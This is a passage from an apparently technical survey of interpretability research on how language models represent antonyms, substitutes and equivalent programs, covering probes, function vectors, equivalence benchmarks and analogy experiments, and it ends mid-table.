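Whether the words appear in the same sentence probably matters most. When "hot" and "cold" appear together, Llama can connect them before its representations reach the probe. *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) reports that in 17.7 million sentences of American English, 97% of adjective antonym pairs occurred together more often than chance would predict, compared with 76% of synonym pairs. Antonyms were also closer together. Among nouns, an average of 15 words separated them, compared with 25 for synonyms. A model trained on such text might learn to expect "cold" near "hot" without representing the two as opposites, and a probe could detect that expectation when the words share a sentence, but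 not when they come from separate sentences.

Averaging the hidden states raises a different problem. Suppose the words in a template had no influence on each other's vectors. A linear probe on the average would then add up a separate contribution from each word, and for sentences of equal length

score(hot, cold) + score(tall, short) = score(hot, short) + score(tall, cold)

Such a probe could never rate both real pairs above both mixed ones. It could still recognise words that typically have opposites, which might be enough to separate antonyms from random pairs such as "dog" and "table". Prefixes could also help, since the filters Diera and Scherp describe would let through pairs such as "able" and "unable". Testing the probe on mixed pairs such as "hot" and "short" would show how much of the 0.98 comes from single words.

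The low scores have their own weaknesses. Cao and colleagues could use a pair only when both its words fell on the same side of the split between training and test data. With four-way splits, that leaves roughly 8 antonym pairs in each test. F1 also falls when a relation is rare. A probe that finds 98% of antonyms and mislabels 5% of other pairs as antonyms would have an F1 of 0.90 in the balanced data of Diera and Scherp, but 0.58 in the data of Cao and colleagues, where antonyms make up 3.5% of the examples. The rarity of antonyms therefore explains part of the gap, but not a drop to 0.15, LLaMA's F1 before any subtraction.

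The choice of layer may contribute too. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe identifies tokens less well near the final layers, where predicting text increasingly shapes the hidden states. Cao and colleagues used the final layer for their main results, while Diera and Scherp found their signal mostly around the middle layers. Running both probes on the same pairs, once in shared sentences and once in separate ones, would show which difference matters.

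### Why opposites look like substitutes

Opposites usually differ in one respect and agree in the rest. "Hot" and "cold" both describe temperature, and both can complete "the water is ...". *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses this example to explain why their vectors are similar. A model trained to predict text has to give both words a fair probability in that sentence, so representing them alike helps it predict. Words from the same category pose a similar problem. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) points out that "cat" and "dog" can look as similar as true synonyms, and that newer models still have this problem.

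Whether two words can fill the same gap in a sentence is a poor test of whether the things they name can do the same job. Salt and honey can both complete "add two teaspoons of ... to the dough", but yeast can feed on honey and not on salt. A model needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as sentences about what happened to the dough.

A shared sentence can also hide differences that a model would otherwise represent. Garcia (2021), in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context*, compared "We're going to the airport by coach" with the same sentence ending in "bus" and in "bicycle". A model passed if the vectors for "coach" and "bus" were closer to each other than either was to the vector for "bicycle". Random guessing would pass a third of the time. On 68 English examples of this kind, BERT passed 44% and fastText 57%.

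BERT did far better at telling apart two senses of one word, such as a coach that carries passengers and a coach who trains a team. When each use was in a different sentence, it was right 98% of the time. So BERT used the context to select a sense, but when different words shared a sentence, the context made their vectors too similar. This complicates the context-shifted similarity hypothesis, because a recipe could make every candidate ingredient's vector more similar to sugar's, even if the ingredient can't replace sugar.

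Garcia's test also shows how synonymy and functional equivalence differ. A bicycle and a bus can both get someone to the airport, so placing "bicycle" near "coach" might be correct in a test of substitutes, although it is an error in a test of synonyms.

### Words that fit their sentence

Lexical substitution comes closer to functional equivalence. The task is to replace a word in a particular sentence with another that fits and preserves the meaning, and the answer need not be a dictionary synonym. *What Substitutes Tell Us* (Kremer, Erk and colleagues, 2014) describes a collection in which crowdworkers gave at least six substitutes for each of about 15,500 words. They could read the whole sentence and two more sentences of context. They replaced "show" with "exhibition" and "conference" in a sentence about a trade event in Dubai, and with "program" and "series" where it meant a television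 show.

Language models can generate substitutes for a word, but they need to consider both the sentence and the original word. Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, found that a model that can't see the original word proposes words that fit the sentence but may mean something else. A model that can see it tends to propose close synonyms or other forms of the same word. The researchers gave the model two versions of the sentence, one with the word and one with a gap in its place. The model still proposed some antonyms, which they filtered out with WordNet.

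Lexical substitution differs from functional equivalence. A baker can replace sugar with honey in dough, but changing "sugar" to "honey" in a report of what the baker used would make the report false.

The closest thing to a substitution probe is in *Putting words in context* (Aina, Gulordava and Boleda, 2019), which studied an LSTM, an older type of language model. The probe was trained to turn a word's hidden state into the average vector of the substitutes that people had suggested. Its output had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that average, compared with 0.45 for the word's ordinary vector, so the hidden states contained some information about which substitutes fit the sentence. The probe did worse when the substitutes were far from the word's usual meaning. For "company" in the sense of companionship, people suggested "friend" and "visitor", but the probe's output was closest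 to "firm" and "corporation".

*FlavourBench* (2026) tested ingredient vectors against substitutions recorded for real recipes. On average, the actual substitute ranked above about 78% to 81% of the ingredients in its food group, compared with 50% expected by chance. These vectors come from specialised ingredient models, so the results are not direct evidence about a language model's hidden states. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) trained a probe on pairs of hidden states to detect whether two positions in a string corresponded to the same state of a simple abstract machine. This is a kind of functional equivalence, but it doesn't involve purposes or real objects.

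### What a probe's score can show

A probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov (2021) reviews this and other limits in *Probing Classifiers*. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained models on data in which a property never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.

A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. A common check is to train a second probe on shuffled labels, which can succeed only by memorising. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe for the colours of objects put the right answer in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but the probe with shuffled labels did at least as well in every model, so the high score is not evidence that the first probe read colour from the representations.

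A probe can score well above chance even on a network that has learned nothing. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) used probes to detect when one step of an AI agent's work depended on another. When the model's trained weights were replaced with random ones, the probe scored 0.755, where 0.5 is chance. The positions of the steps alone gave 0.792. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain why in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* A linear probe can recover almost any smooth property from a large enough set of random non-linear features, and about 100 were enough in their simulation.

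A probe's failure is just as hard to interpret, because the information may be at another token or layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Steerable but Not Decodable* examined 72 combinations of model and task. In five of them only a non-linear probe recovered the answer, and in another five no method did, although function vectors could still steer the model. The low synonymy scores that Cao and colleagues report therefore don't show that LLaMA lacks information about synonyms.

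A probe for "can be used instead of" would need test cases that rule out easier explanations. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. It tests a probe for whether statements of the form "x is a c" are true, using concepts absent from training and near misses, which are objects that belong to a broader concept but not to c. For substitution, a researcher could train a probe on cooking and test it on tools, and include near misses such as erythritol, which can replace sugar as a sweetener but not as food for yeast. The same ingredients should also appear in both valid and invalid cases, because a probe could otherwise score well by learning that honey is a common substitute.

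## Tests with equivalent statements and programs

Training a probe for substitution requires labeling which substitutions work, and for ingredients and tools those labels can be debatable. Translations, sums, theorems and programs have clearer standards. Two sums are equivalent if they have the same value, and two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every valid input. Researchers can therefore collect equivalent pairs that look different and non-equivalent pairs that look alike.

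### Two programs that differ on one kind of input

*LongHarness Bench* (2026) asks AI systems to find all the equivalent pairs among 200 Python programs. Some of the programs count the values greater than or equal to a target, and a similar one counts only the values greater than it. Suppose the values are exam marks and the target is a pass mark of 50:

| Marks | Program A counts marks of 50 or more | Program B counts marks above 50 |
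|---|---|---|
| 34, 61, 78 | 2 | 2 |
| 34, 50, 78 | 2 | 1 |

The programs agree unless a student scores exactly 50. If marks are whole numbers and the pass mark is always a half mark, such as 49.5, no student can score exactly the pass mark, so either program can replace the other. The permitted inputs are part of the context, so changing them can make a valid substitution invalid.

Whether two programs count as equivalent also depends on the purpose. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) gives the example of two sorting methods that produce the same list at different speeds. Their outputs are equivalent, but a system with a tight time limit might be able to use only one of them. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter standard that compares both the output and the variables left in memory when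 the programs finish.

No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so researchers often run both programs on test inputs. They would wrongly label programs A and B as equivalent if the inputs didn't include a mark of exactly 50.

Experiments with such pairs can support three claims: that a model has similar hidden states for the two items, that it correctly judges whether they are equivalent, and that it uses the equivalence to swap them only where the result stays correct. One claim can be true without the others. For example, programs A and B differ by a single character, so a model could have nearly identical hidden states for them even if it correctly judged that they are not equivalent.

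### A shared space for translations, sums and code

The semantic hub hypothesis is that a model converts inputs in different languages and formats into a shared space, where inputs with similar meanings are close together. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, named it after a theory that one region of the human brain combines information from the different senses. Their basic test compares an English sentence x with its Chinese translation y and an unrelated Chinese sentence u:

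sim(h(x), h(y)) > sim(h(x), h(u))

Here h is the hidden state at the last token, and sim is cosine similarity. Across four models and 5,260 translated sentence pairs, the hidden states of translations were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers.

Wu and colleagues also used the "logit lens", which applies the model's final prediction step to an earlier layer's hidden state to find the word it is closest to. When Llama-3 read Chinese text, its hidden states from about layer 17 to 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the hidden states in the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English.

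A model could pass the basic test by representing only topics, since an unrelated sentence usually has a different topic. A stricter test compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with two formal descriptions of who did what. One was correct, and the other used the same words but swapped the names, making Evelyn the seller. The sentence's hidden states were more similar to those of the correct description, although the difference was small in BLOOM, the weakest model. The hidden states therefore carried some information about people's roles as well as the words.

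Wu and colleagues compared sums and products written in digits with others written in words. Exact translations, such as "5+3" and "five plus three", were the most similar. Pairs with the same value but different numbers, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", were less similar, but more similar than pairs with different values. This last difference may come partly from how close the numbers are. The second number was always between 1 and 9, so the first numbers of two sums with the same value can differ by at most 8. Numbers that close may have similar hidden states whatever the sums add up to.

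The evidence for code is more limited. After a comma in a Python list, the hidden states in Llama-2's middle layers were closer to the English word "and" than to the next item. Before a function argument, they were closer to the argument's name, such as "start" or "end", than to the value the program passed. This suggests that the model represents a value's role before predicting the value. But Wu and colleagues found that the match between a whole function and its English description was often too abstract to produce similar hidden states.

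### Changing the output through the shared space

Wu and colleagues then tested whether models use this space. They took the difference between Llama-3's hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model was continuing Spanish or Chinese text. This changed the sentiment of the continuation about as well as adding the difference between the Spanish or Chinese words for "good" and "bad".

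In the arithmetic experiment, the model was about to complete "4=1+" with 3. The researchers added the difference between its hidden states for "two" and "three". At the best strength, in more than 90% of 846 sums, the model wrote the smaller number and then added 1, as in "4=1+2+1". The difference between the English number words therefore affected which digits the model wrote. The final "+1" is weaker evidence, because the model could work it out from the text "4=1+2".

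The code experiment used Python's `range` function, where `range(5)` and `range(0, 5)` produce the same numbers. Adding the difference between the vectors for the English words "start" and "end" made Llama-2 switch from the short form to the long one in up to 67% of 159 cases. The experiment doesn't show whether the model represented the two forms as equivalent.

A shared space can also arise without training on several languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that rotating a hidden state from an English-only model and inserting it into a separate German-only model changed the German model's factual prediction in 85% of cases. Even so, *Double Trouble* (2026) found that adding a second training language changed where a model placed English concepts, with the largest changes in the middle layers.

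### Theorems that cluster by field

Mathematics provides a harder test, because two fields can express the same idea in almost entirely different words. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (Ye, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MELD, a dataset built from 270 pairs of equivalent statements. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 30 pairs for each of nine combinations of fields, such as graph theory with linear algebra and measure theory with probability theory. The researchers reviewed the pairs and edited some to make the wording less similar, then used GPT-5.5 to check that the statements were valid and equivalent.

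One pair consists of two definitions of the identity map. In set theory, it is the function that sends each member of a set A to itself. In category theory, which studies objects and the arrows between them, it is the arrow e from an object A to itself that changes nothing when combined with another arrow, so f∘e = f and e∘g = g. If the objects are sets and the arrows are functions, both definitions give the same function. Let f be the function that sends each member of A to itself. Then f∘e = e, but the category-theory definition also requires f∘e = f, so e = f. In other categories the arrows need not be functions, so this equivalence also depends on context.

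Ye and colleagues tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector and are common in search engines. They embedded all 540 statements and checked how often a statement's partner was its nearest neighbour, or among its nearest 5 or 20:

| Model | Nearest | Nearest 5 | Nearest 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 2.8% | 11.1% | 31.7% |
| KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B | 10.4% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
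| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 13.7% | 45.0% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 17.0% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| harrier-oss-v1-27b | 19.4% | 48.3% | 78.5% |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 25.0% | 62.8% | 88.9% |
| MathLeap-Qwen-8B | 27.2% | 63.1% | 89.8% |
| MathLeap-Octen-8B | 28.9% | 63.7% | 89.8% |

A random choice among the other 539 statements would find the partner about 0.2% of the time, so the vectors carry information about equivalence. But even the best model usually placed another statement nearer than the partner. Ye and colleagues found that statements mostly clustered by field. Their plot of 30 pairs shows statements about vector spaces in one group and their equivalents about modules in another. Counting how often the nearest statement came from the same field would measure this clustering more directly.

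The two MathLeap models are versions of Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Octen-Embedding-8B that were trained further to place formal and informal versions of the same theorem close together. This training improved their results on MELD, even though MELD contains no formal code. However, both models became worse at finding duplicate questions on MathOverflow, so training for one kind of equivalence made them less sensitive to another.

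Nearest neighbours matter for substitution because a model that relied on similarity would choose the closest candidate. Models also differ most in their nearest neighbours. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) uses RSA to compare 16 language models on ordinary web text. The correlation between two models' patterns of distances averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 over the closest pairs. Two models could therefore both place honey and sugar among foods but differ in which food is closest to sugar.

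### Programs in the middle layers

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, compared hidden states for equivalent programs that were written in different languages or differed only in their variable names. Similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8–15 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 31–43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A probe for grammatical structure was least accurate within those ranges, at layer 9 of Llama and layer 36 of Qwen. Yin and colleagues conclude that these layers represent what a program does more than how it is written.

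High similarity between equivalent programs is not enough to support that conclusion, because a model might represent all programs alike. *Parallel-SFT* (2026) raises this problem and adjusts for it. After training on versions of the same program in several languages, a model had more similar middle-layer states for equivalent programs in Go, PHP and Ruby, three languages absent from that training data. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) subtracts the average similarity of programs that solve different problems. This does not control for near misses, such as a correct program and a version with one error, which share a topic and most of their text.

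To tell whether two programs are equivalent, a model has to track what each one does as it runs. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a small model on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text showed where the robot started and finished, but not the steps between. Probes could still read the robot's intermediate positions and directions from the model's hidden states. Probes did worse when they were trained to read the states that would result if the commands had different meanings, which suggests that the model had learned the real meanings and the probes hadn't worked them out from the text. These programs had no loops or branches, so the task was much simpler than following ordinary code.

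### Judging whether programs are equivalent

Maveli and colleagues introduced the SeqCoBench benchmark in 2024 to test directly whether models can judge if two programs are equivalent. They edited short Python programs in ways that either preserved or changed what the programs did. Renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop changes much of the text but preserves the behaviour, while replacing `+` with `-`, or `True` with `False`, changes the behaviour but little of the text.

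Maveli and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a method ranks equivalent pairs above non-equivalent ones. A random ranking would score about 42. Simple text-matching measures scored 48–55. Of eight language models, CodeLlama-13B scored 71 and the other seven scored 34–51. The edits that were hardest to detect reversed a program's behaviour but left it close to the original in embedding space.

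Newer models do far better on such edits, but programs by different people remain harder. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 97% of a sample from SeqCoBench. They built PolyHuman from people's solutions to programming competitions in C++, Java and Python. For each problem and language, they randomly chose two solutions that passed every test and one that failed. They labelled two passing solutions as equivalent, and a passing and a failing solution as non-equivalent. Nine models judged 500 pairs from each of 15 types, covering every combination of languages.

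The table gives accuracy for five of the models, averaged across languages:

| Model | Same language, equivalent | Same language, different | Two languages, equivalent | Two languages, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82% | 88% | 83% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% | 93% | 63% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 55% | 67% | 57% | 60% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 38% | 67% | 33% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 5% | 99% | 2% |

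o4-mini's results changed little when the two programs were in different languages. Llama-3.1-8B accepted almost every pair as equivalent, so its high scores on equivalent programs don't show that it can recognise equivalence. On EquiBench, an earlier test with equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, its accuracy was 54%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the models in which Yin and colleagues found similar hidden states for equivalent programs. The comparison is imperfect because they used the base version, while Sun and colleagues used the version trained to follow instructions. Still, it suggests that similar states for equivalent programs don't guarantee correct judgements. This may be because incorrect solutions to the same problem also have similar states, but neither study measured that.

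o4-mini's answers depended less on whether two programs were really equivalent as the problems got harder. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs it accepted as equivalent fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, while the share of non-equivalent pairs it accepted rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. It was also more likely to accept pairs with similar code, even after the researchers accounted for difficulty, length, language and the correct answer. This effect was much smaller than that of the correct answer, so o4-mini wasn't judging by code similarity alone.

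### Why the judgements fail

Sun and colleagues then ran o4-mini three times on each of 900 pairs. Its answer varied on 18% of them. They examined 81 pairs that it usually got wrong, nine of which it got right when they asked it to reason step by step. They sorted the other 72 by cause:

| Cause | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Missed a detail of how the program runs | 21 |
| Concluded too early from a similar overall method | 11 |
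| Misunderstood a language feature or built-in function | 11 |
| Misinterpreted a property that decides equivalence | 6 |
| Lacked knowledge of the mathematics or the problem | 5 |
| Confused the definition of equivalence | 1 |
| The model was right and the label was at fault | 17 |

In one example, o4-mini missed an edge case in a search function. If a list contains the same value more than once, the function may return the position of any copy, but the rest of the program needed a particular one. The two programs could therefore give different outputs for some lists with duplicates, even if they agreed on every list without them.

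Four of the 17 faulty labels involved programs that passed all the tests but differed on another input or could crash. The other 13 involved problems with several acceptable answers. For example, if a problem asks for any route through a maze, two programs can both solve it but print different routes. Their outputs aren't equivalent, but either program can replace the other if the purpose is to find a route. The disagreement comes from how equivalence is defined, not from an error in the model's reasoning.

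The researchers also gave the 81 pairs to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models got 24 of them wrong, and both of the other models corrected 19 of o4-mini's errors.

### From a correct verdict to correct use

A model can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five recent models to prove that pairs of programs were equivalent. The models had to match up parts of the two programs and state how their variables were related before and after each part. Software then checked each claim and whether the claims fitted together.

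One pair of programs calculated a row of pixels in an image. The first reset the variables x and y at the end of each pixel, and the second reset them at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but wrongly said that x and y always matched at the start of the main loop. They can differ between the two resets, for example (0, 0) in one program and (5, 0) in the other. The final results still match because the second program resets its values before using them.

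Across 1,000 attempts, the models gave the correct verdict 90.6% of the time but produced an acceptable proof only 56.4% of the time. Feedback from the checker raised the second figure to about 80%. The gap varied between models:

| Model | Correct verdicts | Accepted proofs without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% |

Both figures are easy to misread. Every pair was equivalent, so a model that judged every pair equivalent, as Llama-3.1-8B nearly did on PolyHuman, would have scored 100% on verdicts. Of the 436 rejected proofs, 170 failed because the software couldn't read their format, so their rejection is weak evidence about the reasoning in them.

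A model that can judge or prove that two programs are equivalent must also check that the equivalence applies before using it. For example, before replacing program A with program B in a grading system, the model has to check whether a student could score exactly the pass mark. A direct test would keep both programs the same, change which marks are possible, and see whether the model makes the swap only when it is safe.

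Questions asked in different languages provide some evidence about whether models use shared representations, since a model should be able to apply what it knows in one language to another. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) found that shared representations may help a model answer consistently but aren't sufficient. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compared hidden states during reasoning in English with those in other languages. In German and other widely used languages, the states were nearly as close to the English ones when the answer was wrong as when it was right.

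Skill at judging one kind of equivalence also does not always transfer to another. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) trained a model to judge whether programs in the language Haskell behave the same. The model improved most at making the same judgment about Python programs that used different algorithms or variable names. It improved little or not at all on tasks that involved low-level code and a different definition of equivalence.

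## Interventions that show how a relation is extracted and applied

Probes and similarity scores don't show which information a model uses, so researchers also change part of its internal state and see whether its answer changes. Many of these experiments start from a prompt with a few example pairs, such as "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", followed by a new word. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes one hypothesis, that the model first computes a representation of the task from the examples and then applies it to the new word. If so, a model could fail at either step.

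### How to extract and insert a function vector

A function vector is a vector built from attention-head outputs that makes a model carry out a task. Todd and colleagues extract one for antonyms like this:

1. They collect prompts with example pairs that the model answers correctly. For each attention head, they average its output at the last token, where the model is about to answer.
2. They make a second set of prompts with shuffled answers, so that "hot" might be paired with "small". These examples no longer have a consistent relation.
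3. They run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. They repeat this for every head and many tasks, then select the heads with the largest average effect.
5. They add up the average antonym outputs of those heads. The sum is the function vector.

If a shuffled prompt ends with "clean" and replacing one head's output raises the probability of "dirty" from 0.05 to 0.30, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.25. GPT-J has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues used the ten with the largest effects. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the example pairs.

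To insert the vector, the researchers add it to the hidden state of the last token in a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French:

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, new word only | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
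| Llama 2 70B, new word only | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test used only words that the model got right when given ten proper examples, so these figures measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector can trigger. The choice of heads mattered, since GPT-J was only 9.5% accurate when given the new word alone if the average of its whole hidden state was added instead.

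The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% with it. The vector lost most of its effect when the researchers inserted it in late layers, which suggests that the layers after the insertion point have to do further computation to find the answer.

### The same relation in different question formats

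A vector that represented only the relation would stay the same however someone asked the question. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) with seven relations, including synonymy, antonymy and cause and effect. They wrote prompts for each relation in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice in English. They used two versions of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

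Function vectors did not represent a relation consistently across question formats. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to zero. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations had an average similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question.

Opiełka and colleagues then used RSA to look for heads that represent the relation whatever the format. Such a head should produce similar outputs for two prompts that share a relation, and dissimilar outputs for two that don't. They scored each head by how well its outputs fitted this pattern, and added up the outputs of the best heads to make a "concept vector". Concept vectors grouped prompts mainly by relation, although they kept some information about the format.

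The two methods selected mostly different heads. In each of the four models, they shared none of their top five heads and at most four of their top 20.

To compare how strongly the vectors steer a model, the researchers wrote prompts that mixed two tasks, such as giving antonyms and translating into French. One prompt ended with "salty". Without any intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained most when they added an antonym vector, in percentage points:

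| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | first parts of two French antonyms, +31 and +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector carried the language and layout of its source prompts along with the relation. The bracket appeared because answers in the multiple-choice prompts began with one. Across 100 prompts for each relation, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects when they didn't. Concept vectors did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt has already introduced.

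Patching within a single format could favour heads tied to that format, so the researchers also inserted head outputs from one format into prompts in another. The most influential heads still included several of the function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads. So the heads that represent a relation most abstractly have little measurable influence on the answer. They may detect the relation for other heads to act on, or they may be a backup that the model rarely needs. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

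Models use yet another set of heads when a task is given as an instruction. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared example pairs with instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". The two methods shared only seven of their 20 most influential heads in Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and four in those with 8 billion. Adding the vectors from both methods usually worked better than adding one, though for some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

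Some relations may have no representation shared across prompts. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next" in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*. Some prompts used familiar lists, such as the days of the week. Others used arbitrary rows of symbols such as ". a c . * b . d", where the answer for "previous" is "c", the nearest letter before the star. The vectors for the two kinds of prompt did not match. They grouped by which familiar list the prompt used, or by whether the items were words or letters.

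Neither paper tested the relation "can replace", but these results suggest that a vector for it extracted from yes-or-no questions could differ from one extracted from recipes. A researcher would therefore need several prompt formats to separate the relation from the format.

### Why a model gets an analogy wrong

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They filtered out cases where the model could fail because it doesn't know who wrote *1984*, or succeed through a strong association between *1984* and Orwell without using the first pair.

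They began with 50,000 analogies made from pairs in a large knowledge base, leaving out relations with several possible answers or answers that change over time, such as "head of state". One analogy matched Persuasion and Jane Austen with 1984 and George Orwell. To check that the model knew both facts, they asked it to complete "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is", and they dropped analogies that failed this check. To exclude shortcuts, they removed "Jane Austen", or the whole first pair, and dropped the analogy if the model still answered "George Orwell".

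Between 1,733 and 2,600 analogies remained for each model. Llama-2-13B completed 47% of its set correctly, Gemma-7B 43% and Qwen2.5-14B 57%, so the models often failed to complete analogies between facts they could recall. These percentages probably understate their ability on ordinary analogies, because the shortcut filter removes easy ones. For the experiments on internal states, the researchers sampled 500 correct and 500 incorrect cases for each model.

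#### Which words matter, and what they carry

Attention knockout stops one token from drawing information from another. Lee and colleagues blocked the final token's attention to earlier parts of the prompt, in one fifth of the layers at a time. Blocking attention to "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer, while blocking "Persuasion" had little effect. Because the model processes text from left to right, the hidden state for "Jane Austen" can already contain information about *Persuasion*, so the final token depends less on attention to the title itself. When the model answered incorrectly, blocking the linking word "as" in the early and middle layers also had a large effect, suggesting that some errors arise there.

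They then used Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a second prompt so that the model's output describes it in words. The second prompt contained labelled pairs, such as Japan and Tokyo with the label "capital of", and ended with an unlabelled pair, such as *The Sign of Four* and a placeholder. When they inserted the hidden state of "Arthur Conan Doyle" at the placeholder, the model produced the label "author of".

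A similar test checked whether a hidden state contained facts about the person or work, such as people and places that Wikipedia mentions alongside it. These facts were present in both correct and incorrect cases, but the relation was much harder to recover in incorrect ones, so a missing relation could explain many of the errors. However, the second prompt named the other half of the pair, so the model might have inferred "author of" from the book title and the writer's identity instead of reading the relation from the hidden state.

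#### Correcting the errors

Two further experiments tried to distinguish failures to extract a relation from failures to apply it. In the first, Lee and colleagues took analogies that the model had completed incorrectly and replaced the first pair in each with a pair from an analogy it had completed correctly. Both pairs had the same relation (author, composer or official language). If the model now answered correctly, the original first pair had probably caused the error.

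For analogies that the model still got wrong, the second experiment copied the hidden state of the second item, such as "Jane Austen", into the position of "as". It tested every combination of source and destination layer, and the reported result is from the best one.

| Share of errors corrected | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
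| By patching, out of those that remained | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| In total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

The patching percentages apply only to the errors left over from the first experiment, so the first two rows can't be added directly. Of 1,000 errors by Gemma-7B, a new first pair would correct 384 and leave 616. Patching would correct 38.1% of those 616, or about 235. The total is 619, or the 61.9% in the table.

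The errors that remain after replacing the first pair are good evidence of a separate problem with applying the relation. In a left-to-right model, the hidden states for "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as" are the same whatever comes next, so the replacement pair gave the model the same hidden states that had led to a correct answer in another analogy. Those states may have been good enough for an easy question but not for a harder one, so some of these errors could still have come from poor extraction.

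Patching then showed that some of the needed information was already in the model but had not reached the right place. It worked best when the researchers inserted the hidden state at "as" in the early layers, which left the model many layers to use it. The patching percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best pair of layers after seeing the results. The percentages also cover only three relations.

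People seem to have a different difficulty. Lee and colleagues cite research in which people mostly struggled to find the relation but could usually apply it to a new case once they had found it.

### Matching the parts of two stories

To recognize an analogy between stories, a model must match several things at once. Lee and colleagues tested models on 360 questions about which of two stories is analogous to a source story. The correct option shares the source's underlying structure but few of its words, while the distractor shares many of its nouns but has a different structure. They gave each model every question twice, with the options in both orders, and counted a success only if the model chose correctly both times. Llama-2-13b-chat succeeded on 42% of the questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 55% and Gemma-2-9B-it on 61%. Guessing independently each time would succeed on 25%.

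The researchers measured how well two stories matched with the Mutual Alignment Score. Two tokens are a mutual best match if each is the other's nearest token in the other story. The score is the number of such matches divided by the number of tokens in the shorter story. In one example, water in a house matched air in the lungs. Suppose that the similarities between those four words were:

| | air | lungs |
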